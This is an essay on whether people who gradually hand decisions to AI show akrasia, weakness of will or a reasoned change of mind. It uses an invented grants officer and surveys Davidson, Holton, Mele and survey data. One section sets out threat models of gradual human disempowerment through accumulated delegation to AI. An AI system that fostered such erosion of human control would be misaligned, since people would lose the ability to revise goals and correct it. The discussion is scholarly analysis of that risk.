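# Weakness of Will or Change of Mind? Explaining Gradual Handovers of Decisions to AI

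## Handing over decisions in small steps, and why the diagnosis matters

People who work with AI systems tend to hand over decisions gradually. They begin by asking for a summary, later accept a ranking, and after some months approve whatever the system proposes. Few ever explicitly decide to stop making the decisions themselves. Someone who ends up approving an AI's choices without checking them may have failed to live by their own standards, or may have changed those standards, sensibly or not.

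Philosophers have argued about related questions since antiquity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Socrates denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse of two courses. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, was certain that people do. This is traditionally called akrasia, which means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging, at that moment, that another open option is better. Richard Holton has held since 1999 that weakness of will is a different failing, the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the very desires it was meant to defeat. Two other explanations compete with these. Temptation may change what a person judges best, so that they act on the new judgment (a judgment shift), or the person may have reasonably changed their mind in response to new evidence or better reasoning.

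### Nadia's year

An invented case helps to distinguish these explanations. Nadia awards small grants for a charity. In January she judges that she should read every application herself, and she uses an AI assistant only to summarise them. In spring she starts with the summaries and skims the applications that look weak. By summer the assistant ranks the applications and she reads the top half. By autumn she reads only the few it marks as close calls. In December it picks the winners and she approves its choices without reading the applications. She never explicitly decided that an AI should award the grants.

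That much is compatible with at least five accounts of her December:

- She still thinks, as she approves the list, that she should be reading the applications.
- She had resolved in January to read them all, and on evenings when she was tired she gave way.
- She has come to think, as the deadlines pressed, that reading them is pointless.
- She checked the AI's choices against her own and found them better.
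- Her funders' deadlines leave her no choice.

Some of these explanations can be true together. If Nadia broke her resolution, she may also have thought, as she broke it, that she ought to be reading. The funders' deadlines belong on the list because a person with no other option looks just like someone who has given way or changed her mind, though she has done neither.

Real users follow a similar pattern. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of people who use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy. Anthropic attributes this to users building trust and setting more ambitious tasks, and to improvements in the product. Those are mostly good reasons, but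 the same increase could also occur if some users had merely grown tired of checking.

Taking small steps is not evidence of weakness either. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this in 1990 with a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells. A man carries an implanted device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one. He gets $10,000 for each turn, the added pain is negligible, and he may never turn the dial back. Each turn looks worth taking, yet he may end at a setting so painful that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to zero. He need not have broken a resolution or acted against his own judgment at any stage, and his comparisons of neighbouring settings could stay the same throughout. Nadia's year may have followed this pattern. An important difference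 is that she can go back, since she can open the folder of applications any morning, at least while she has the time and still remembers how to judge them.

### Judgment, preference, intention and resolution

The five Nadias differ in what they think, want and plan, and everyday speech runs these together.

A person's better judgment is their overall verdict on which option is best, and it can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jimmy, who picks a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal although he judges the cereal healthier. This is not odd, because health is one consideration among several and Jimmy thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered. Joseph's case is odder, because he does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered. If Nadia remarks in December that reading the applications would be fairer to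 the applicants, she has judged reading better in one respect, as Jimmy did with the cereal. She acts against her better judgment only if she also thinks she should be reading them, even counting the hours and the tedium.

A preference is someone's ranking of one thing above another, and it can be as brief as a mood. Economists have at times wanted something more observable, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no mention of mental states. Economists have largely not followed this radical proposal, and Nadia's case suggests one reason for caution. If preferring is just choosing, then in every version of her case where she was free to read and did not, she preferred not to, and there is nothing more to ask about her. Under the ordinary notion, she can prefer to go home this evening and still think that staying to read would be better.

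An intention settles what to do. A person can want two incompatible things, and want one of them more, without having settled on either. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention from a predominant desire and stresses that an intention involves commitment.

A person can intend to do something before starting on it, as when a reviewer intends to write about a book that is still unopened. Holton, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that intentions are useful because they end deliberation and let people coordinate. Once Nadia intends to have a reading week, her colleagues can plan around it. Judging that she should read the applications does not yet give her that intention, since she might think so all year without ever planning to read them.

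A resolution differs from an ordinary plan in that it is meant to hold firm against desires the person expects to have later. Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* gives the example of someone who judges in the morning that it will be better to work that evening, and wants to, but knows that by evening they will want something else more. So they decide in the morning to work. Holton notes that a diner who switches restaurants on a whim is fickle, whereas a person who drops a resolution because of new desires faces the more serious charge of weak will. Nadia made a resolution in January if she foresaw the tired evenings and decided to keep reading everything despite them. If she only thought that reading everything was the right way to run a grants programme, she had a judgment, and perhaps a plan, but no resolution to break.

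### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual handovers might matter much more across a whole society than they do for one charity's grants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in capability or any AI plotting to take power. These systems now serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought to run. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has reason to keep them productive and willing. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason, and one that depended on taxes from AI profits might have even less. As AI replaces people, both forms of influence weaken. Firms and states that keep humans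 in charge lose ground to competitors that do not, and a loss of human influence in one system spreads to others, for instance when companies use their growing wealth to shape the law. In the extreme case, people could no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and might not even be able to secure their own subsistence.

This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Kulveit and his co-authors list measuring the loss of human influence among the tasks still to be done. The argument does not assume that anyone is weak-willed. Individuals and institutions follow their incentives, and those who resist lose their place to those who do not. The version of Nadia whose funders leave her no time fits this account best, although each of the other versions would add just as much to the total loss of human influence.

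*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar route, which it calls accumulated delegation: each transfer of a decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals. The paper also notes that people delegate all the time and keep ways of changing the objectives, the rules and who has authority. On that view, delegation becomes dangerous when people lose the ability to make those changes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, offering a framework on which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On this framework, how much Nadia has given up depends largely on what she cares about. If she wants the money to reach the best applicants, and the AI does find them, she may have given up very little. If she thinks that applicants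 are owed a human reader, she has given up the very thing she cares about.

Giving up authority is not always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the disempowerment of individual users to the thesis of Kulveit and his co-authors, but distinguishes this disempowerment from deference because adults sometimes enter relationships of authority voluntarily.

### Which of her wants should the assistant serve?

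One might hope that a well-behaved assistant makes all this harmless. Good behaviour here means what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls intent alignment. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), and that name is more useful because other writers use "alignment" more broadly. Kulveit and his co-authors, for example, apply the word to whole societies, and use it to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want.

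Christiano defines alignment by an assistant's motive, not by its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do whatever H wants and was mistaken about what that was. Better information would improve the assistant but not make it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask a question, weighing how much the choice matters to H and how sure it already is against how annoying the interruption would be.

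Christiano also considered large handovers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. A person can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. Nadia, by contrast, can understand her applications, which are written in plain prose, so the difficulty of the material cannot explain why she stopped reading them.

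Asking H would resolve the apples case, because H has a settled taste and the assistant only lacks that information. Nadia's assistant could have complete information about her and still be unable to tell what she wants. That information might include her judgment in January that she should read every application, her wish now to have the list approved by six o'clock, and whether she still thinks she ought to be reading. The definition requires the assistant to do what she wants but doesn't specify which of these counts. Christiano acknowledged this gap, writing that "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that working out what the expression means is part of the alignment problem.

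So an aligned assistant could carry out a handover that its user would have rejected. It might misread her, as with the apples, and mistake a tired click for a considered decision. Or it might read her correctly at every step, doing what she wanted in March, June and December, and still arrive at an arrangement that Nadia would have refused in January if someone had described it to her. Kulveit and colleagues make the corresponding point about societies, which can drift from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals. They conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient.

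This doesn't mean the assistant should hold her to January. If she has compared its choices with her own and found them better, an assistant that kept handing the folder back to her would waste her evenings and leave the applicants with worse decisions. The assistant needs to know why she changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes the same point about machine learning, where developers train systems on people's moral judgments and find that those judgments change over time. An AI could follow the latest preferences, the earlier ones or some combination, and the right choice depends on the reasons for the difference. The paper separates "legitimate" changes, which a system should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. A change that came from fuller deliberation would probably count as legitimate.

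Asking Nadia would help in some versions of the December case. If she still thinks she should be reading, she can say so. But the Nadia who came to find reading pointless under pressure and the Nadia who ran a careful comparison may both sincerely answer that the AI should choose, even though they reached that view differently. The assistant may even have influenced how she reached it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that users refine, reinterpret and sometimes reconstruct their preferences as they live with the consequences of AI-supported decisions. Nadia may therefore have had no fixed preference in January for the assistant to find.

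One response is to consider what a person would endorse later as well as what they want now. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system guided only by preferences voiced during use favours earlier or momentary states of mind, and that people may regret the results. It proposes a test of reflective endorsement, which is how far a person still supports the whole course of events when judging it by their preferences at some final time T. This test would detect a problem if Nadia were appalled in the new year at what she had signed. It would have more difficulty if she had come to think reading pointless, because if the deadlines changed her judgment and the change lasted until T, she would look back over the year and approve of it.

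## The first view: people delegate against their better judgment

In the first version of Nadia's December, she approves the AI's list while thinking she ought to be reading the applications. Discussions of cases like hers usually start from Donald Davidson's essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). Davidson used both "weakness of the will" and "incontinence" to mean akrasia, but Holton later distinguished akrasia from weakness of will.

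### Davidson's definition and the puzzle

Davidson defines a person as acting akratically if she does something intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Nadia meets all three conditions. She clicks "approve" on purpose, she knows she could open the folder of applications, and she thinks opening it would be better even though it would take up her evening.

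Berkich (2006) points out in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* that the definition covers any judgment about what is better, whether moral or not, and whether reasoned or made in a snap. The person need only believe that an alternative exists. Berkich also retells an example of Davidson's, in which a man throws a fallen branch from a park path into a hedge and then worries, on the tram home, that it may stick out and hurt someone. He judges that it would be better, all things considered, to stay on the tram, but he gets off and puts the branch back where he found it. His lapse is an excess of conscientiousness. The definition therefore also applies to people who do work themselves when they judge it better to delegate. A grants officer, for example, could be convinced that the AI chooses better than she does and still sit up until midnight reading every application.

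Davidson saw that two attractive principles seem to make such actions impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as P1 and P2, and in slightly different words they are:

- P1: A person who wants to do y more than x, and thinks she is free to do either, will do y intentionally if she does either one intentionally.
- P2: A person who judges that y would be better than x wants to do y more than x.

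Nadia judges that reading would be better than approving, so by P2 she wants to read more than she wants to approve. She also thinks she is free to do either, so by P1, if she intentionally does one of the two, she reads. But she intentionally approves the list. So either one of the principles is false, this description of Nadia is wrong, or the principles can be read in a way that is consistent with her case.

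In the 1950s, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare concluded that descriptions like this one must be wrong. He argued that judgments about what one ought to do exist to guide conduct, and that they can do so only by including a command to oneself, "Let me do y", because nothing else settles what the person is to do. Someone who sincerely assents to that command carries it out, if the time has come and they are able. So on Hare's view, if Nadia could read the applications now and does not, she does not genuinely judge that she ought to.

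Hare could explain what looks like akrasia in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do what they think they should, like Medea in her fury. Others use "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what most people, or the people with authority on such matters, would say. The second explanation probably fits some users of AI. A person who says "I know I should read these properly" may be describing her employer's policy, which she privately thinks is silly. But it is much harder to believe that everyone who says such things is either unable to act differently or only reporting other people's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers Hare with J. L. Austin's example of taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner without snatching or losing control. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", Austin wrote, and a person can approve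 a list of grants just as calmly.

One could also escape the puzzle by denying that judging something best has any special connection with doing it. Hare thought this was the only alternative to his own view, and he thought it absurd. Someone who believes one stone is the roundest nearby and picks up another has done nothing that needs explaining. If "best" worked like "roundest", the same would be true of Nadia, but her behaviour does puzzle people and may well puzzle her.

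### Judging on the reasons and judging outright

Davidson kept both principles and examined the judgment that the akratic person acts against. People weighing a decision begin with judgments relative to particular considerations. Nadia can judge that approving the list is better given the hour, and that reading is better given what she owes the applicants. She doesn't contradict herself, because neither judgment is a verdict on what to do.

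She can then weigh several considerations together, and eventually all those she thinks relevant. Suppose that in light of them all (the hour, the applicants, the AI's decent record, the trustees' confidence in her), she judges that reading is better. This is her all-things-considered judgment. Davidson's central claim is that this judgment is still relative, since it only describes how a body of reasons bears on a choice, and so it differs from the unconditional judgment that reading is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the akratic person to Hercule Poirot, who may see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without having concluded that Mustard did it.

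P1 and P2 concern unconditional judgments, while akrasia is defined in terms of all-things-considered judgments, so a person can be akratic even if both principles are true. As Richard Holton's lecture handout *Akrasia* (2009) explains it, the person judges one option best relative to all the considerations available to her, and another best relative to some of them. She then draws her unconditional conclusion from the smaller set and acts on it. In Nadia's case, the smaller set might contain only the facts that it is twenty to six and that she wants to go home. From these she concludes that approving is better, and she approves.

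Nadia has been irrational, but she has not contradicted herself, because "reading is better in light of all my reasons" and "approving is better" are logically compatible. Davidson held that a rational person accepts the principle of doing whatever one judges best in light of all the relevant reasons one has, which he called the principle of continence. It is the practical counterpart of the rule that one should believe the hypothesis which all the available evidence supports. Nadia violates the principle of continence. She has a reason to approve the list, because she wants to go home, but in her own judgment she has no good reason to approve it rather than read. Davidson concluded that people in her position cannot fully understand their own behaviour.

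The account has the odd consequence that anyone who acts akratically must, on some level, have concluded outright that the akratic option is better. Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, sets out two standard complaints. The first is that this makes ordinary weakness look like lunacy. Someone who accepted that all the evidence shows smoking probably causes cancer, and then concluded that it probably doesn't, would strike us as worse than weak. The second is that it is false to experience. If a colleague asked Nadia whether she thought approving the list was better than reading, she would say no, and there is little reason to think she would be insincere.

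Michael Bratman had made this point in 1979 with the case of Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how Sam can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached a verdict and to be acting against it, whereas Poirot had all the evidence but had not yet reached one. Davidson can't allow Sam's case, because P1 and P2 rule out intentional action against an unconditional judgment whenever the person thinks she is free to follow it. Berkich, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher David Pears, calls the excluded case "last-ditch akrasia".

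Davidson admitted that one might quibble with the wording of his principles, so the objection may call for a repair rather than a new theory. Henden suggests a repair on which a person who acts intentionally need only judge that the action is worth doing, or good enough, not that it is better than the alternatives. She can reach that judgment from a small part of her reasons, without comparing anything. Nadia could then find the AI's list good enough to approve while still thinking that reading would be better. This believably describes someone clicking through a screen at the end of the day, and it doesn't require her to hold the strange belief that Davidson's account attributes to her.

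### When wanting outruns valuing

Other philosophers gave up P2. In *Weakness of the Will* (2005), Alfred Mele argues that how strongly people want something need not match how much they value it. People decide what is best largely by assessing the things they want, but how strongly they want something also depends on how soon they can have it, how vividly they see or imagine it, and where they direct their attention. A student can believe that studying tonight would be better than going to a party, even after taking the fun of the party into account, and still have a stronger desire to go.

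Mele's explanation fits the use of AI assistants well. The finished list is on Nadia's screen, and her free evening begins as soon as she accepts it. Reading would make the awards slightly fairer to people she has never met, some months from now. She can judge correctly how much each benefit matters and still feel more drawn to the nearer one.

But a desire that moves people regardless of what they think begins to look like a compulsion. If Nadia was compelled, she did not act freely, and so was not akratic. Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, objects that accounts which separate motivation from evaluation have trouble distinguishing weakness from compulsion. Gary Watson had gone further and argued that nobody freely acts against their better judgment. Suppose a woman takes a second drink although she judges that she should not. Watson says she can't have chosen not to resist,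 because that choice would amount to a change of judgment. She also can't have thought that resisting wasn't worth the effort, because her judgment already implied that it was. If she underestimated the effort, her fault was misjudgment rather than weakness. Watson concludes that she was unable to resist.

Mele denies that choosing not to resist always amounts to a change of judgment. He imagines a boy, Alex, who agrees to become blood brothers with a friend and judges it best to cut his own palm at once. As the knife nears his skin, he stops on purpose. Alex has abandoned his choice, but he hasn't changed his mind about what was best, and he is annoyed with himself for losing his nerve. Mele adds that few desires are irresistible, because people can usually counter a desire by, for example, turning their attention elsewhere or promising themselves a reward.

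Mele also distinguishes weak people from compelled ones by how much it would take to change their behaviour. Reviewing Mele's later book *Backsliding* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Levy is persuaded that this is a difference, but not that it proves weak people are free. It may be easier to imagine Levy lifting 120 pounds above his head than 200, but it does not follow that he freely fails to lift the 120. The analogy seems weaker for Nadia than for a drinker. If a trustee had emailed at twenty to six to ask why the youth theatre had missed out, she would have opened the folder, and opening it takes no strength that she lacks. In *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, August Gorman proposes a different test. A weak person, unlike a compelled one, on reflection gives some weight to acting on the desire for a purpose beyond getting rid of it. Nadia wants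 her evening for its own sake, so she counts as weak on this test too. If she does think that she should be reading, there is little reason to doubt that she is free to do so.

### The case that AI users are akratic

So akrasia is probably possible, and delegation to AI is a likely place to find it. People can usually still take the option they think better, but the tempting one is quick, pleasant and always at hand. *The Last Temptation of Claude*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, makes the most direct case for this view. Its author describes being tempted to have Anthropic's assistant summarise a paper instead of reading it, or file notes on a book instead of working out what the book meant. The temptation continues after the decision to use the assistant. Someone who means to rewrite its draft is tempted just to revise it, then just to edit it,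 then just to skim it. Nadia passed through much the same stages in a year.

The essay gives three conditions for akrasia: the person must have a standard to act against, must be aware of falling short of it at the time or shortly afterwards, and must struggle. Davidson does not require a struggle, and Austin's calm diner suggests that Davidson was right not to. But Davidson is stricter about timing, because the person must hold the contrary judgment during the act. Someone who contentedly approves a list on Thursday and is ashamed of it on Friday may meet the essay's second condition, but does not meet Davidson's third.

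The essay distinguishes two kinds of akrasia. In clear-eyed akrasia, a person thinks "I shouldn't smoke" while lighting the cigarette. In means-end akrasia, she believes that she should be healthy but tells herself that one cigarette won't hurt, so she need not see it as a breach of her standard. The essay places temptation by AI in the second group. People tell themselves that AI is just a tool, that the core ideas were theirs, or that they will review the output anyway. The essay adds that AI makes matters worse than cigarettes do, because people hand over the deliberation they need to see through their excuses.

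Clear-eyed akrasia fits Davidson's definition, but means-end akrasia fits it only if the person doesn't fully believe her excuse. Suppose Nadia tells herself "I'll look over the list anyway" and half knows that she won't. If she still judges that reading tonight would be better, and uses the excuse to avoid thinking about it, she is akratic. If she believes the excuse, she thinks she can approve the list tonight and still do her job properly, and she no longer judges that reading tonight would be better. She still believes in general that she should make the decisions herself, but Davidson's third condition requires a judgment about the two options in front of her. Amélie Rorty pointed out in 1980 that practical reasoning can break down at several points, for instance when someone misdescribes her situation and so fails to see that her own principle applies to it. Only a failure at the last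 point, where she reaches the right conclusion but doesn't act on it, is akrasia in the strict sense. If Nadia believes her excuse, her reasoning fails earlier, and if temptation produced the excuse, her case is a judgment shift.

By its own account, then, the essay describes a habit that is mostly not akrasia as Davidson defines it. Its idea that AI is a "meta-temptation" that removes the conditions for ordinary temptation supports this. Someone who asks for a draft before deciding what she thinks has no opinion for the draft to contradict. In December, Nadia has no view about the youth theatre's application because she hasn't read it, so she can't be acting against her judgment of which applications should win. If she is akratic, she is acting against her judgment of how she should decide.

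Tamar Schapiro's account (2021, 2022) might seem to fit this case well. She thinks that calling weak-willed action a mistake in deliberating understates the fault. The weak-willed person has, in her phrase, abandoned her "post as deliberator". On Schapiro's Kantian picture, an inclination puts pressure on people before they have decided anything, and the will's job is to decide what to make of it. A person can evade that job and let the inclination carry her along, as though she were only an animal with instincts. Schapiro regards this as bad faith, since nobody can really stop being the one who decides.

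Nadia has in some sense left her post, but delegating a decision differs from fleeing it. Someone who appoints an arbitrator, or asks a doctor to choose between two drugs, stops deliberating about a question because she has already deliberated about who should answer it. If Nadia had considered who should decide and chosen the AI, she would have remained at her post. Instead, she handed over the decisions little by little because she was tired, without ever considering that question, which comes close to what Schapiro describes. The charge of bad faith also fits, because the awards still go out in Nadia's name and she could stop them. But Schapiro's weak-willed person leaves instinct in charge, while Nadia leaves a system that compares the applications and can give reasons for its ranking, so the applicants may get a better hearing than they would from a tired reader.

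### When the better judgment is the worse guide

Akratic delegation may not always be a fault. Davidson thought that akrasia is necessarily irrational. Alison McIntyre (1990) and Nomy Arpaly (2000) replied that a person's better judgment may itself be mistaken or poorly supported, and that someone who acts against it can be acting on better reasons than the ones behind the judgment. McIntyre discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. His judgment rests on the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out, among other things, his friendship with Jim. Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless, sad and unmotivated, but discounts these feelings each time she reconsiders. Her talents don't suit the subject, and the students who thrive in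 the programme are very unlike her. If she quits on impulse, against her better judgment, she does what she has most reason to do.

Arpaly treats a best judgment as one belief among others, and an action that conflicts with it may agree with most of what the person believes and wants. The blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes her stronger claim that following a bad judgment can make a person significantly irrational when defying it would make them only trivially irrational. Another post, *acting rationally* (2019), notes that Arpaly does not recommend acting against one's best judgment. Such advice would be hard to follow, because deciding to trust an impulse over one's judgment changes that judgment.

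Nadia could be like Emily. She decided in January, before she had seen the AI's work, that she should read everything. Since then she may have noticed that the AI spots good projects in clumsily written applications, and that she marks more harshly after the thirtieth one. If she dismissed all this as the kind of thing a lazy person would say, kept her view, and guiltily approved the list, her guilt would be a poor guide to what she has reason to do.

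Whether Nadia acts rationally depends largely on what moves her. Emily's unhappiness came from the same mismatch that gave her reason to leave, and Huck's reluctance came from his friendship. Robert Audi, who also defends the possibility of rational akrasia, requires that the beliefs and wants the judgment neglects bring about the action. If Nadia approves the list because months of good choices have made her trust the AI, she may meet this requirement. If she approves it because she is tired, she does not. She would be just as tired if the AI chose badly, so if it chose well, the applicants would be lucky and she would deserve no credit.

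Defenders of the traditional view can accept all of this and still find something wrong. Someone who concludes that the balance of reasons favours reading the applications, and then does not read them, has reasoned badly in practice, however well the grants turn out. That seems right, but it criticises only the mismatch between her judgment and her action. She could also remove the mismatch by revising her judgment, and the criticism gives her no reason to read the applications instead.

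### A year with few moments of conflict

A larger problem is that this view explains single acts, while a handover consists of many. An act is akratic only if the person judges at the time that she should act otherwise. Nadia may have thought "I should be reading these" on the first evening she skimmed, and perhaps again before a trustees' meeting. On most evenings the thought probably didn't occur to her, and once the new routine was a habit, less and less prompted it.

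When Nadia did ask the question, she may have asked it about a smaller choice. In autumn she was choosing between reading the top half of the AI's ranking and reading only the close calls. As with Quinn's dial, a person can compare each setting with the next without ever comparing the current one with zero. Nadia might have sincerely judged that reading the close calls was the best use of her evening, and that judgment would support what she did.

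One could relax the requirement. Levy (2011), in *Resisting 'Weakness of the Will'*, observes that people can know something dispositionally, without having it in mind. Someone eating ice cream may truthfully say afterwards that she knew all along that she shouldn't, although the thought never crossed her mind as she ate. If a standing judgment like this is enough, Nadia could have been akratic on every evening of the year. Levy draws a different lesson, that weakness of will does not require having a contrary judgment in mind. Part of his case rests on experiments on willpower depletion, which later researchers have questioned, but the distinction between knowing something and having it in mind does not depend on them.

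Relaxing the requirement makes it easier to diagnose weakness of will, but harder to check whether the diagnosis is right. If someone asked Nadia in June whether she ought to read every application, she might say yes because she still believed it, or because she had said so in January and had not thought about it since. Her conduct violates her judgment only in the first case. If it conflicts only with a judgment she used to hold, that shows at most that she has changed her mind.

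## The second view: people drop a resolution too easily

Nadia can be weak-willed for giving up a resolution, even though she can't be akratic for acting against a judgment she no longer holds. Richard Holton drew this contrast in his 1999 article "Intention and Weakness of Will". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his account of weakness of will differs from akrasia in two ways. The weak-willed person acts against an intention rather than a judgment about what is best, and the conflict can be between what she decided earlier and what she does now. Nadia is therefore weak-willed if she made a resolution in January and later gave it up for the wrong reasons, even if she was not at odds with herself on any evening of the year.

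### What Holton counts as weakness of will

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but keeps eating it, which makes him akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time to a rare steak, he is also weak-willed. If he instead cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and never intended to stop, Holton finds that odd, and even culpable, but would not call it weakness of will.

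Abram Feldman's undergraduate thesis, *Weakness of Will: Holton's View and a Criticism* (2013), recounts another version of the example in which only the date varies. A man resolves on 1 December to give up meat from 1 January. Throughout December he eats meat despite thinking it would be best to stop, but he does not yet seem weak-willed. If he is still eating meat on 2 January, he does seem weak-willed. His judgment is the same in both months, so the difference must come from the resolution.

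Holton counts only unreasonable revisions as weakness of will, because some resolutions should be dropped. Someone might resolve to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and find after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Holton thinks persisting would then be the failing. In his view, whether a revision is reasonable depends on whether the tendency behind it is reasonable to have.

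His definition also requires, in an amendment he credits to Alison McIntyre, that the resolution be defeated by the kind of desire it was made to resist. Suppose Nadia made her resolution to guard against tired evenings. In June the chair of trustees, who is keen on AI, drops a hint, and she stops reading applications to please him. She may be too eager to please, but she has not given in to the desire she was guarding against.

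Holton also exempts people who come to believe that their resolution rested on a false premise, even if that belief is unreasonable. This exemption could cover many users of AI. If Nadia resolved to read everything because she thought the assistant couldn't make sense of a budget, and a salesman then persuaded her that it could, her fault is gullibility. But Holton adds that the new belief must not be a rationalisation prompted by the desires she had resolved to defeat. If she believed the salesman because it was late and she wanted to go home, the exemption does not apply.

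Resolutions are useful against temptations that come in small doses. Holton describes a smoker who wants to give up soon more than he wants any particular cigarette. For each cigarette, though, he prefers smoking it to resisting it, because he can smoke this one and still give up soon, and so he never gives up. Nadia likewise wants to remain the person who awards the grants, and she can skim the weak applications tonight and still be that person. A resolution sets a point, perhaps an arbitrary one, after which the next exception is a breach. The man with Quinn's dial, for example, could have resolved never to go past ten. Holton thinks that keeping a resolution takes effort, and that people do it by exercising willpower, which he regards as a faculty separate from desire.

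### Two failings that come apart

Akrasia and weakness of will often occur together, because people tend to resolve to do what they think is best. But Nadia could show either without the other. In the table, "resolution broken" means she unreasonably dropped her resolution because of the tiredness it was supposed to withstand.

| | Resolution broken | No resolution broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Akratic** | Nadia resolved to read every application. Tired, she approves the AI's list unread, and thinks as she does so that she should be reading. | Nadia thinks that she should be reading, but never intended to. She approves the list and admits that she is inconsistent. |
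| **Not akratic** | Nadia resolved to read every application. One tired evening she decides that reading is pointless after all, and approves the list without misgivings. | Nadia never resolved to read every application and doesn't think that she should. She approves the list and goes home. |

If Nadia is akratic but breaks no resolution, she is like Holton's unrepentant meat-eater. She might even show some resolve. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgment. Nadia would be an example if she had resolved, under pressure from a trustee, to leave the awards to the AI, and held to this every time she felt she ought to open the folder.

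Holton gives several examples of weakness of will without akrasia. Feldman retells one of them as the story of Gabe, who has no preference between two breakfast cereals but will be in a hurry at the shop. He resolves to buy one of them even if he sees the other first, but when he does see the other first, he buys it. He had no judgment to violate, because he thought the cereals equally good. In another example, which Holton takes from Thomas Schelling, a boy who wants to be a polar explorer resolves at bedtime to sleep without a blanket. In the night he is cold and resolves to use a blanket the next night, but the next evening he goes without one again. He seems weak-willed both times. If he has one steady judgment about what is best, he can be akratic only once in each cycle.

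The Nadia who decides that reading is pointless would be a more common case. Holton notes that the desires that undermine a resolution can also affect a person's judgment about what is best, in which case giving in need not involve akrasia. McIntyre, whose 2006 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, argues that this does not make this Nadia more rational than the one who gives in with a bad conscience. Both have tried to manage themselves and failed, which is a defect, though not always a grave one. If anything, McIntyre prefers the person who gives in while remaining clear about her reasons. If akrasia were the only serious charge, people could escape serious criticism by talking themselves out of their standards.

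### What people mean by "weakness of will"

In 1999 Holton also claimed that his account captured the everyday notion of weakness of will, and that philosophers had invented the idea of weakness as acting against one's judgment. Alfred Mele tested this in 2010 by surveying university students, and May and Holton describe his results in *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010). When Mele asked the students to define "weakness of will", about 15 percent mentioned doing something that one believes or knows one should not do, and only one student mentioned doing something that one had decided or resolved not to do. When he offered two definitions, 49 percent chose the one about belief, 33 percent chose the one about decisions, and the rest thought them equally accurate or inaccurate. May and Holton give these answers little weight because they think people are better at applying a concept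 to cases than at defining it.

Mele also told students about Joe, a smoker who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to quit that night but never manages to decide to. Joe breaks no resolution, yet 80 percent agreed that he "displays some weakness of will". The result varied with the wording. When Mele changed the statement to say that Joe did not display any weakness of will, only 58 percent disagreed. In a yes-or-no version, 73 percent said that he did display some. May and Holton also worry that some readers may have thought Joe had resolved to decide and then failed to, because he remarks that he will have to psych himself up to make the decision. They add that it is easy to agree that someone displays "some" weakness of will.

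Their own first experiment used four stories, which they gave to 97 people around a Californian university. Newman breaks his diet against both his judgment and his plan. Christabel begins an affair that she thinks a mistake but fully intends to have. Rocky decides to play football although he thinks he shouldn't, and then loses his nerve, so he ends up doing what he judged best. Kima has an affair with no scruples and no contrary plan. Since the stories differed in much else, a second experiment with 274 students used variations on a single story about Carl, whose doctor has advised him not to skydive. Participants rated their agreement that the character displayed weakness of will from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with these average results:

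| The character acts against | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| both judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

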